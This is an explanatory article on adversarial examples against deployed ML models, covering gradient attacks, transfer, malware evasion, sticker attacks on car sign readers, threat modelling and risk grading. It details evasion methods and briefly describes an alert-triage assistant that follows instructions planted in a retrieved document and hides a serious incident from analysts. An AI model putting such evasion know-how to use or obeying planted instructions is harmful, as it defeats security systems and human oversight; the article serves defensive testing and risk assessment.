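# Adversarial examples against deployed machine learning models: rating the risk, testing, hardening and detection

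## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, while the input's true meaning or function stays the same. The model is often a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as malware and harmless files. An attacker might alter a photograph of a dog with a pattern too faint for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it "cat" with high confidence. Security engineers call this evasion. OWASP's *Threats through use*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, gives the example of a spammer who words an email so that the filter lets it through. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion, which targets a trained model, from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the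 training data and so changes the model itself.

The problem is older than the current generation of AI. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces it to work from 2004 on, in which a few well-chosen edits to an email got it past linear spam filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, gave a general method that also worked on non-linear classifiers, and used it to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in large image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made changes to photographs that were too small to notice, and a leading image network of the day labelled every altered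 copy an ostrich. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a faster, single-step version of the attack and proposed a reason why it works.

### The definition and the perturbation budget

Write $f$ for the classifier and $x$ for an input to which $f$ gives the correct answer, $f(x)$. The attacker looks for a change $d$ such that

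$$f(x+d) \neq f(x), \qquad \text{size}(d) \le \epsilon.$$

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. It is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that the input's meaning stay the same. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions of an adversarial example. The first requires only that the model's answer change, the second that the new answer be wrong for the new input, and the third that the new answer differ from the original input's true label. All three agree if the model was right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true class. With a larger budget, they can disagree. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until it really is a 7, and the model changes its answer from 3 to 7, the result is an adversarial example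 under the first and third definitions but not the second, because the new answer is correct.

A budget can be too large without anyone noticing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget above 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey square. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier defence that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, where no classifier could reach that accuracy against a competent attack.

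Researchers usually measure the size of the change $d$ in one of three ways. Suppose an input has four numbers and the attacker changes them by 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0.

- The largest change to any element is 0.04. This is the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$.
- The Euclidean length is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$, written $\ell_2$.
- The number of elements changed is 2, written $\ell_0$.

For images, the maximum norm is the most common, with budgets written as fractions such as 8/255. A digital image normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small pictures in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 values at once. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency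 and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, following RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models. These budgets are conventions and are not based on any limit a real attacker faces.

### One attack worked by hand

A simple example is a linear classifier that takes 1,000 numbers as input. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and labels the input "harmless" if the score is positive and "malicious" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the input in this example scores +3.

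The attacker may change each input by at most 0.05. They lower the input by 0.05 where the weight is +0.1 and raise it by 0.05 where the weight is −0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but the 1,000 changes together lower it by 5, from +3 to −2, which flips the answer. A limit just over 0.03 would have been enough.

If the attacker had made changes of the same size but in random directions, most of them would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.16. The number of inputs matters as much as the direction of the changes. With ten inputs instead of a thousand, the attacker would have to change each one by more than 3 to flip the answer.

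Goodfellow and colleagues put this in general form: with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the worst change within a budget $\epsilon$ moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. The budget per input stays fixed while the effect grows with $n$. (The formula holds $m$ constant. If the weights shrink as inputs multiply, the effect grows more slowly.)

A neural network has no single list of weights to read the directions from, but it has a gradient. The gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, tells the attacker for each pixel whether raising it slightly would make the error larger or smaller. Training computes the same kind of quantity for the model's parameters, and the same software computes it for the input. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

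$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. For the linear classifier above, this is the calculation just done. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A deeper network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Random noise is again much less effective. Szegedy and colleagues found that a digit classifier still got 51% of images right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

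### Many small steps

The single step assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the edge of the budget. In a deep network it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, a pixel that starts at 100 with a budget of 8 must stay between 92 and 108. If a step of 2 takes it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a thorough tester restarts it several times and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same loop of gradient step and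 projection on their PDF files.

Mądry and colleagues tested this attack by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't do much better. The evidence covers only gradient-based attacks on two small image sets, and it doesn't rule out rare inputs with higher loss that gradients fail to find.

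### The attacker's goal and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer. The targeted attacker therefore changes the input to lower the loss on the chosen label instead of raising the loss on the correct one. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the label ("ostrich") and searched for the smallest change that produced it. With only two classes, as in malware detection, the two kinds of attack are the same. With many classes a targeted attack is harder, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same images to different resolutions and found that a targeted attack needs only modestly more distortion, and that the difference shrinks as resolution rises.

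Access to the model matters more in practice. In a white-box attack, as in everything described so far, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a query attack, the attacker doesn't need the parameters, but sends many trial inputs to the deployed model and uses its answers to work towards an input that succeeds. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model that they own or train and that behaves much like the target, then sends it to the target, possibly just once. NIST instead groups attacks by the attacker's knowledge, using "black-box" for little or none and "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

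Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic of these, because companies keep parameters secret and can limit how often attackers query a model. Their argument depends on the attacker having similar training data, which is easy to get if the model was trained on public image sets but may be much harder to get if it was trained on a company's private records.

Testers use a few standard measures to compare attacks. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 94.1% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Its robust accuracy was 3.7% at a budget of 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255.

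The figures below come from Mądry and colleagues, for a CIFAR-10 network they hardened by training it on attacked images with their correct labels (adversarial training). The budget is 8/255 throughout.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | White-box | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
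| 7 steps, built on a separately trained hardened copy | Transfer | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, built on an ordinarily trained copy | Transfer | 86.0% |

The same network at the same budget thus has a "robust accuracy" between 46% and 86%, depending on the attack. The lowest figure is the most credible, but it is still only an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it further. Counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, 45.8% robust accuracy corresponds to an attack success rate of roughly 48%. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack's goal. Crawford and colleagues report 61.6% for their own hardened network at 8/255, but their attack was targeted, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

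### Text and files

Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can follow a gradient in tiny steps, but text and files are made of discrete units. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no token halfway between two others. Changing a byte in a program from 65 to 66 may do nothing or may stop the program from running, so the numerical size of the change is not a useful measure. The budget is therefore usually the number of tokens or bytes that the attacker may change or add.

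The gradient is still useful as a rough guide. Biggio and colleagues picked the possible change that best aligned with the gradient. Attacks on language models now use a related gradient-guided search over tokens.

Their PDF experiment shows how the constraints differ from those on images. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The changes did not have to be invisible, but the file had to keep working as malware. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was still almost always enough to get past a linear detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. As in the hand-worked example, the attack added the keyword with the most helpful weight until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. An attacker who lacked the detector's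 parameters, and instead used a substitute trained on 100 files the detector had labelled, did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first looked much safer in this test because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards the keyword counts of known harmless files, it succeeded. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

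Text adds a further difficulty because a reader can see every changed word. Someone has to judge whether the altered message still means the same thing, which can't be determined by counting tokens.

### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a close to linear way. Common designs have this property because it makes them easy to train, and the sum worked out above applies to any near-linear function of many inputs. Before 2014 the usual guess was nearly the opposite, that deep networks were too irregular, with pockets of error scattered between the training examples. As evidence for near-linearity, they could point to a successful one-step attack derived from it, the vulnerability of plain linear models, and the fact that errors fill broad regions along the attack direction instead of isolated pockets.

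Later work casts doubt on the strict version of this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so if the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial copy should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network bent more along the attack direction than along random directions. Only the weaker claim that many small coordinated changes add up seems to hold. That is enough to explain why the one-step attack works at all, and the bending helps explain why attacks with many steps work better.

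A related line of argument blames high dimension itself. Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved that, for a class whose probability density never exceeds $U$, a correctly classified image with $n$ values has an adversarial example within mean squared change $\gamma$ with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

If $U$ stays bounded, this bound tends to 1 as $n$ grows, for any classifier that gives the class less than half of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the assumption fails on real images. As resolution rises, each class concentrates in an exponentially shrinking part of the space, so $U$ can grow fast enough to make the bound uninformative. Attacks still got easier with resolution in their experiments, on both ordinary and hardened networks, as predicted, but the proof doesn't cover this case. They leave open whether the cause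 is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

The other main explanation is that adversarial examples come from patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number, and call it useful if it correlates with the true label $y$ (taken as +1 or −1), so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot g(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst change within the budget. Training for accuracy teaches a model to use any useful feature, including faint patterns that people neither see nor use, and an attacker can reverse these patterns with a small change.

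In their main experiment, they picked a class for each training image without regard to its content, altered the image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. They then trained a new model only on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it scored 63.3% when the new classes were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, while guessing would give 10%. The second result is stronger evidence because, under a fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

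So brittle but predictive features exist and attackers exploit them, but Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that they explain all adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked whether each successful attack also shifted the copies' answers. At 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks barely shifted them, which suggests that those attacks exploited a blind spot in one particular network and not a feature of the data. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. When they built attacks to avoid shifting the copies' answers and trained a new model on the results, it learned nothing useful (7.8% and 11.3% accuracy, about the level of guessing). Both kinds of weakness appear to be real, and the blind spots appear to matter mostly when only small perturbations are allowed.

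Researchers also disagree about what the brittle features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features at all, because a truly useful feature should also help a model learn good general representations of images. Two other papers connect them to things people can recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small fragments of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from many networks reveals recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

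Two more recent papers, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), start from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions to keep apart. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The features therefore overlap. This does little harm on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never produces. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network accepts as belonging to a concept. It also notes that adversarial examples occur among natural-looking inputs, which is a problem for the popular idea that networks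 fail only on inputs unlike natural data. None of these explanations has displaced the others, and they may well describe the same weakness in different ways.

### Why attacks transfer

Transfer is the part of this theory that bears most directly on deployed systems, because it determines whether keeping the parameters secret protects anything. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to models trained for the same task ending up with similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear model both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues trace the similarity to the data, since models that learn from similar data pick up the same brittle features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images described above. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial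 examples.

If that is right, an attack should transfer when it changes features the networks share and fail when it exploits a weakness specific to one network, and transfer should depend heavily on the budget. The evidence fits these predictions. Szegedy and colleagues used the smallest changes that worked, and their examples for one small digit network fooled a slightly larger one only 6.6% of the time (20.3% in the other direction). Larger random noise fooled neither network.

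Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks involving 181 models and found that attackers do better when the substitute and target are both hardened or both ordinary. The last two rows of the table above fit this pattern. Most published benchmarks use only ordinary substitutes, which makes them an easy test for hardened models. Fenaux and colleagues estimate that relying on ordinary substitutes can understate the accuracy lost to transfer attacks by a factor of up to 3.73.

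## Describing the deployed system and its attacker

Robust accuracy and transfer rates describe a model, but whether anyone can do harm by fooling it depends on the product that uses it and on who has reason to try. An assessment therefore starts with a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the system, what they want, what they can reach and what they can change. A camera that reads road signs for a car and a scanner that checks Android apps for malware are both vulnerable to adversarial examples, but their threat models have little in common.

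### What the attacker wants

NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they damage availability, integrity or privacy. Adversarial examples mostly fall under integrity, since they make the system give the answer the attacker wants. A threat model has to be more specific, and it should state the attacker's goal as an event outside the model. For example, the goal might be to get a malicious app onto phones and steal money with it, and getting a malware scanner to label the app "harmless" is a step toward that goal.

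Stating the goal this way often reveals an easier way to achieve it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines a popular scenario in the research literature, in which someone subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. An attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car maker has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker. Altered signs could still be a threat, because a sign that looks intact to people may go unreplaced for much longer than one lying on the ground. But the threat model should include the attacker's reason for choosing an adversarial example over the alternatives.

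### What the attacker can reach

NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control over training data, model parameters, source code and the deployed model's inputs, as well as the ability to query the model. An adversarial example requires only control over the inputs. Query access makes the attack easier, and how much easier depends on the details of that access. The Microsoft security review guide *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) asks whether the model returns raw confidence scores and whether the operator can promptly revoke a customer's access. It also warns that a transfer attack may leave no trace in the operator's traffic, because the attacker does the trial and error offline.

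An attacker can also gain access through a third party. VirusTotal is a public service that runs an uploaded file through about 70 antivirus engines and reports which of them flag it. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) used it to test altered malicious Android apps, with only ten queries per app. The average share of engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, lowered it to 22%. A vendor that limits queries to its own servers may gain little if anyone can query a version of its engine on a public site.

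It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves second. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second can collect samples of an attack and train on them, while one who moves first has to withstand any attack that follows. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adjusting, but the traffic-sign reader in a car that has already been sold probably changes much less often.

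### What the attacker can change and what must survive

Like the PDF files that Biggio and colleagues altered, a modified app has to keep working, and one edit to an app tends to bring others with it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these by-products side-effect features. They ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints:

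- which changes the attacker can make (for example, adding code to a program but not removing any);
- which function or meaning has to survive;
- how ordinary the result must look to a person who inspects it;
- which routine processing the attack must withstand, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Testers often do a poor job of checking that an altered program still behaves like the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass. This method misses any change in behaviour that the tests don't cover. Many earlier studies of Android malware checked little more than whether the altered app installed and started.

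Scano and colleagues reran an earlier query attack, AdvDroidZero, which got 84% of malicious apps past Drebin, a well-known research detector, within 40 queries. To check whether the altered apps still behaved like the originals, they ran a sample of 50 and compared the calls each version made to the operating system. Only 28 did, which reduces the success rate to an estimated 48%. The same check reduced the success rate of their own attack only from 94% to 86%. An assessor can't tell how large the drop will be without running the altered apps.

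For a road sign, the equivalent requirement is that drivers can still read it. If they can't, the attacker has only vandalised the sign, and a road crew will probably replace it.

### Who else sees the input

Much of the image research assumes that an attacker's change to an image must go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would strictly need to meet this condition and found no compelling case. They describe five kinds of limit on what an attacker may submit, each with a different role for the person who sees the input.

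| What the attacker may submit | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that nobody can tell from the original | No compelling case | – |
| A given item, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match | Viewers, who want the attack to work |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras | Guards, who would step in |
| Anything that carries the payload | Spam or malware | The recipient of the spam, but usually nobody for malware |
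| Anything at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone | Nobody |

Keeping the change small matters when someone who sees the input, such as a guard, could stop the attack. Even then, the attacker only has to avoid suspicion, and a limit on how much the pixels change is a poor measure of how suspicious an input looks. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it counts as a large change under any of the usual norms.

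Nobody looks at a malware file's bytes before the scanner decides, so the malware author can add large amounts of unused code. The author also has no reason to keep the edits few or to start from any particular file.

Pierazzi and colleagues require altered malware to look plausible to an analyst. Scano and colleagues dropped this requirement. They argue that evading a detector and deceiving an analyst are separate goals, and that nobody had checked with human analysts whether the earlier attacks looked inconspicuous. Whether the requirement matters probably depends on the deployment. The files' appearance is irrelevant if the scanner releases them automatically and nobody reviews them later, but if an analyst reviews a sample of the released files, a strange-looking one could expose the whole campaign.

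### From a wrong output to harm

A model can be fooled without the product causing harm. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes counting a model's error as a successful attack only if the attacker has a feasible way to cause it under a stated threat model and the resulting behaviour violates an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome the system is supposed to secure, such as safe navigation. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything. In the paper's main example, all the servers and passwords are intact, but an assistant that sorts security alerts retrieves a document containing planted instructions, downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to a human analyst.

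By this standard, a threat model is incomplete until it lists the safeguards that could keep a wrong output from causing harm. For the malware scanner, these might include a second engine, the phone's permission prompts and a user who decides not to install the app. For the sign reader, they might include later video frames, the software that combines them, the braking logic and a driver. These safeguards don't always fail independently. For example, a driver who relies on the dashboard display may have stopped looking for signs.

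Outsiders rarely know what happens downstream of a commercial model, so the most useful evidence comes from tests on finished products.

### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks use printed stickers to hide a sign from the detector. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them in consultation with the original authors and generated each one using two substitute models.

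Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one car that could read both. This gave five functions to attack with six versions each, or 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

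The cars displayed the sign on every run without stickers, and adding stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models.

Both exceptions involved the stop-sign function of the same car. Two of the six versions hid the sign from it on all three runs, and the other four never did. One of the two successful versions was of RP2, the attack with the lowest published transfer rate. FTE had the highest published rate and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it fooled none of the four cars in this test. The published rates were a poor guide to what would happen in a given car, and the low average does not reduce the risk for the car that failed.

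### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Part of the explanation seems to be a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds.

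To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might register it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. As an illustration, suppose that a car has 20 chances to detect a sign and that the outcomes are independent. If an attack hides the sign with 90% success at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

If another attack makes a false sign appear with only 10% success at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability

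$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

So the attack that looks far weaker against the model is far stronger against the car.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so at one chance per second it gets roughly 20 chances. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, and with four chances the two figures become 66% and 34%. The low speed of the rooftop tests probably helped the cars, then. Independence is also doubtful, because successive frames show nearly the same view in the same light. If all the frames succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, however many chances there were.

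Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general measure. They divide the approach, of length $d$, into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack succeeds in each one. With $v$ for the car's speed and $t$ for the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign, the system-level success rate for hiding is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

The exponent is the number of chances within a stretch. For a false sign, the formula is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$.

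The last two columns below apply the hiding measure to white-box attacks on research models.

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Combinations that fooled a car | Average over frames | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When the system's memory is included, two attacks that seemed to work about half the time succeed at most 6.6% of the time, while SIB's success rate falls by about half. Poor performance over one range of distances can cause most of the drop. FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Including memory can also reverse a ranking. On single frames, SIB was about three times as good at hiding a sign as at faking one, but with memory included, faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding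 45.1%.

These system-level figures are calculated, not measured in road tests. They average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. The range for $t$ is wide because the researchers could establish only that one second was long enough for the car to memorise a sign. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if $t$ is 1 second and almost zero if it is 0.05 seconds.

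Memory can't be the whole explanation either, since the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Perhaps the commercial detectors differ too much from the substitute models, but outsiders can't check this. Map data is an unlikely cause, because no map would have shown signs the researchers put up temporarily on a roof.

Wang and colleagues tested four cars, with three runs per combination and attacks published between 2018 and 2022. That isn't enough to show that commercial sign readers are safe. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car the brands sold, so it assumes that each tested model is typical of its brand. On the cars themselves, they tested only hiding attacks, which they found to be the harder kind.

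### Later tests

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study involving two of the same researchers, tested whether cars could be made to detect nonexistent signs. The team printed images meant to pass for roadside logos or street art and drove two commercial vehicles past them ten times per scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign. Only 21% of people shown such images thought they contained a real sign. The earlier figure of 6.67% is therefore not a general success rate for attacks on commercial cars.

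A false icon on a dashboard does not necessarily lead to an accident. To test whether false stop signs change how a car drives, Ma and colleagues ran a complete driving system in a simulator, ten times for each attack. Their signs made the car stop needlessly every time, while those from three older attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range, because the detector recognised the older signs only when the car was close, too late to affect its decision. SIB, one of the older attacks, failed even though its signs had scored well on the memory-based measure. One detection may be enough to put a sign into memory, but it has to come early enough for the car to act on it.

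Other researchers have also found that fooling the detector does not always change what the vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect once the output passed through tracking, planning and control. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried printed patches that together made a detector report a stop sign. In several cases the patches thoroughly fooled the detector, but the car still didn't stop. The researchers don't yet know why and leave the question for further work.

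Many published results still cover only the model and not the rest of the deployed system. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the number of correct readings of a speed-limit sign with stickers on it from 6 to 12 out of 16. The 16 readings came from four models and photographs taken at four distances, the longest 4.6 metres. A car at 35 mph covers that distance in less than a third of a second. The test is a small but fair comparison of classifiers, and it does not test whether a car would obey the sign.

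### What a reviewer should find in the threat model

A reviewer who has never seen the product should be able to answer these questions from its threat model before anyone grades the severity of an attack. Several of the questions are adapted from Marshall and colleagues, and the one about test records follows Allahbakhsh and colleagues.

- What event outside the model does the attacker want, and why would they use an adversarial example instead of something cheaper?
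- What do they see after each attempt (a score, a label or only the product's behaviour), how many attempts do they get, and can the operator cut them off?
- Where else could they practise? Candidates include a substitute model, a purchased copy of the product and a public scanning service.
- Which changes can they make to the real object, and what test shows that it still works or still reads correctly afterwards?
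- What counts as a well-formed input, and what does the system do with anything else?
- Which people see the input, at what point, and would they want to stop the attack?
- Which components and people stand between a wrong output and harm, and which of them could the same input also mislead?
- Does the attacker need one wrong answer or an unbroken run of them, and how early must it come?
- If the model gave wrong answers without triggering any error, how would the operator find out, and how soon could they change the model?
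- For each attack that worked in testing, does the record state the attacker's assumed abilities, the conditions, the share of runs that succeeded and the objective that the attack violated?
- Which of these answers has someone tested on the finished product, and which are still assumptions?

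## Rating the risk and why the result is often medium

A threat model lists what could go wrong, and a risk rating helps the operator decide which of those events to spend money on. Most organisations give each event one grade for likelihood (how often they expect it) and another for impact (how much harm it would do), then combine the two. For adversarial examples the result is often "medium", even though laboratory attacks on undefended models routinely succeed more than 90% of the time.

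### Three cases on a five-by-five grid

The scale below is only an illustration. Each step up means roughly ten times as often or ten times as much harm.

| Grade | Likelihood | Impact of one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 100 years | $1,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 years | $10,000 |
| 3 | Once a year | $100,000 |
| 4 | 10 times a year | $1 million |
| 5 | 100 times a year or more | $10 million, or a death |

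The assessor multiplies the two grades. In this example, a product of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 12 is medium and 15 to 25 is high.

A large email provider's spam filter faces spammers who reword their messages all the time, so the likelihood that a campaign gets past it is 5. A campaign that gets through fills inboxes with junk, steals a few passwords and takes up staff time, so the impact is 2. Multiplying the two gives 10, which is medium.

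To attack **a road-sign reader in a car**, someone has to put something on a real road, usually with little to gain. Published attacks also mostly failed on the four commercial cars described earlier. The likelihood that an attack causes a crash somewhere in the maker's fleet is perhaps 2. The impact is 5 because people could die, so the score is again 10.

**A remote identity check.** A bank opens accounts online by comparing a live video of the applicant with their passport photograph. Fraudsters have a strong motive and can try from home, but the bank has other checks. Suppose a gang gets through about once a year and steals $1 million. The likelihood grade is 3 and the impact grade is 4, so the score is 12, which is still medium.

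The rating in the third case also depends heavily on how the event is defined. A gang can fool a face check with a deepfake, a mask or a stolen photograph. If the assessor counts only small perturbations to the video, the likelihood might drop to 1 and the score to 4, which is low, even though the bank's losses would be the same. It is safer to rate the outcome named in the threat model ("someone opens an account as another person") and list adversarial examples as one way to cause it.

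### Frequent and mild, or rare and severe

On this scale, attacks on the spam filter and the sign reader each cost an average of $1 million a year. The email provider pays about that much every year, in 100 events of $10,000. The car maker pays $10 million in a single event about one year in ten, and nothing in the other years.

The email provider gets new evidence every day. It can measure the share of spam that gets through, retrain the filter and see whether that share falls. Some spam will always get through, so the provider can reasonably aim to reduce the average harm.

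The car maker can't learn from incidents in this way. If attacks cause a crash once in ten years on average, and crashes occur independently, there is a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. If the average is once in 100 years, the chance is 97%. Three years without a crash are therefore very little evidence of which rate is right. The car maker has to test before release, limit what the car does in response to a single sign, and be able to switch the function off across the fleet. A risk register should record both grades, because nobody can tell from "medium" alone which kind of response is needed.

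### Why ratings cluster in the middle

The result is often medium partly because 11 of the 25 cells on this grid are medium. Assessors who are unsure also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and seven of the nine cells that use only grades 2 to 4 are medium.

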